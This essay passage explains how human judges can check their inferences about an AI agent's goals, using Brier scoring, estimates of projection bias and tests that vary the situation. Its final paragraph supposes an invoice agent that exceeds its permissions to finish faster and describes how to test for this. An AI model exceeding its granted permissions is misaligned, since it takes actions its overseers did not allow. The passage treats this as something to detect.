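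People can attribute quite elaborate goals to an agent when they describe those goals in their own words. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched robots that learn by trial and error, and attributed aims such as "avoid breaking any furniture". Some also thought a robot was trying to learn about its surroundings, as in "Map the area out in more detail". Systems that learn this way often explore because their designers build in some random behaviour, so a robot may wander into every corner of a room without aiming to map it. One participant wasn't sure the robot had any goal in mind.

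The grid experiment couldn't show whether observers projected their preferences, because few people have strong preferences between stars and triangles. Researchers could find out by extending the token experiment suggested earlier. They would pay judges for one colour, reward artificial agents for the same colour or a different one, and test whether judges more accurately read the agents that shared their preference.

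### Checks for a judge

Someone who has to judge a real system before those experiments are done can look for the same patterns in her own judgements. She should start by writing down what she expects the system to do, with a probability, before she sees what it does. Otherwise she could easily believe afterwards that she had known all along.

She can then score each prediction by squaring the difference between her probability and the result, counted as 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. Statisticians call the average of these the Brier score, and lower is better. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) paid 120 participants according to a version of it when they inferred the goals of human-robot teams. Suppose a judge chooses between two possibilities, is right 60% of the time and always says that she is 90% sure. Her score is

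$$0.6 \times 0.1^2 + 0.4 \times 0.9^2 = 0.33$$

She would have scored 0.25 if she had said 50% every time, and 0.24 if she had said 60%. Her predictions contain some information, but her overconfidence makes them worse than saying 50% every time.

A judge who is right 70% of the time needs to make about 50 predictions to have an 80% chance of showing that she is better than a coin toss. One who is right 58% of the time, as people were with the grid, needs about 300.

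Comparing judges with different values requires no knowledge of the truth. If Ines and Tom see the same evidence and give it the same weight, the average difference between their judgements depends only on the weight $w$ that they give to their own preferences:

$$j_{\text{Ines}} - j_{\text{Tom}} = w\,(s_{\text{Ines}} - s_{\text{Tom}})$$

Ines put the agent at 5 and Tom put it at 3, while their own preferences were 4 points apart, so $w$ is 2/4, or 0.5. If $w$ is still 0.5 after they have seen 60 more actions, their own preferences are interfering with their readings. Real judges' readings are noisy, so a study would estimate $w$ from many people instead of two.

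If all judges start from the same idea of a typical person, though, this comparison will make them all look unbiased. Judges need to practice on agents whose goals are known, such as the players on the grid, to detect a mistake they all share. Even then, they may do worse with a system trained differently.

A judge can also learn from which wrong answers she picks. Before each prediction, she can note what she would do in the system's place. Suppose there are four options, and she makes 30 wrong predictions in cases where the system didn't do what she would have done. If her errors were random, about 10 would match her own choice. If 20 do, she is probably projecting. She may also find that she keeps choosing whatever seems most mechanical, as a stereotype of machines would lead her to do. In that case, reminding herself that the system isn't human will only make her predictions worse.

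A judge who is unsure what a system is trying to do should gather evidence instead of imagining herself in its place, since doing so made people no more accurate even about other people. Asking a language model is less reliable than asking a friend, because models can be poor at describing themselves. Observing the system in situations where its possible intentions would lead to different actions is better. If the invoice agent has exceeded its permissions, Ines can give it one invoice that it can pay sooner by exceeding them again and another where doing so would save no time. An agent that exceeds its permissions only to finish quickly should stay within them on the second.
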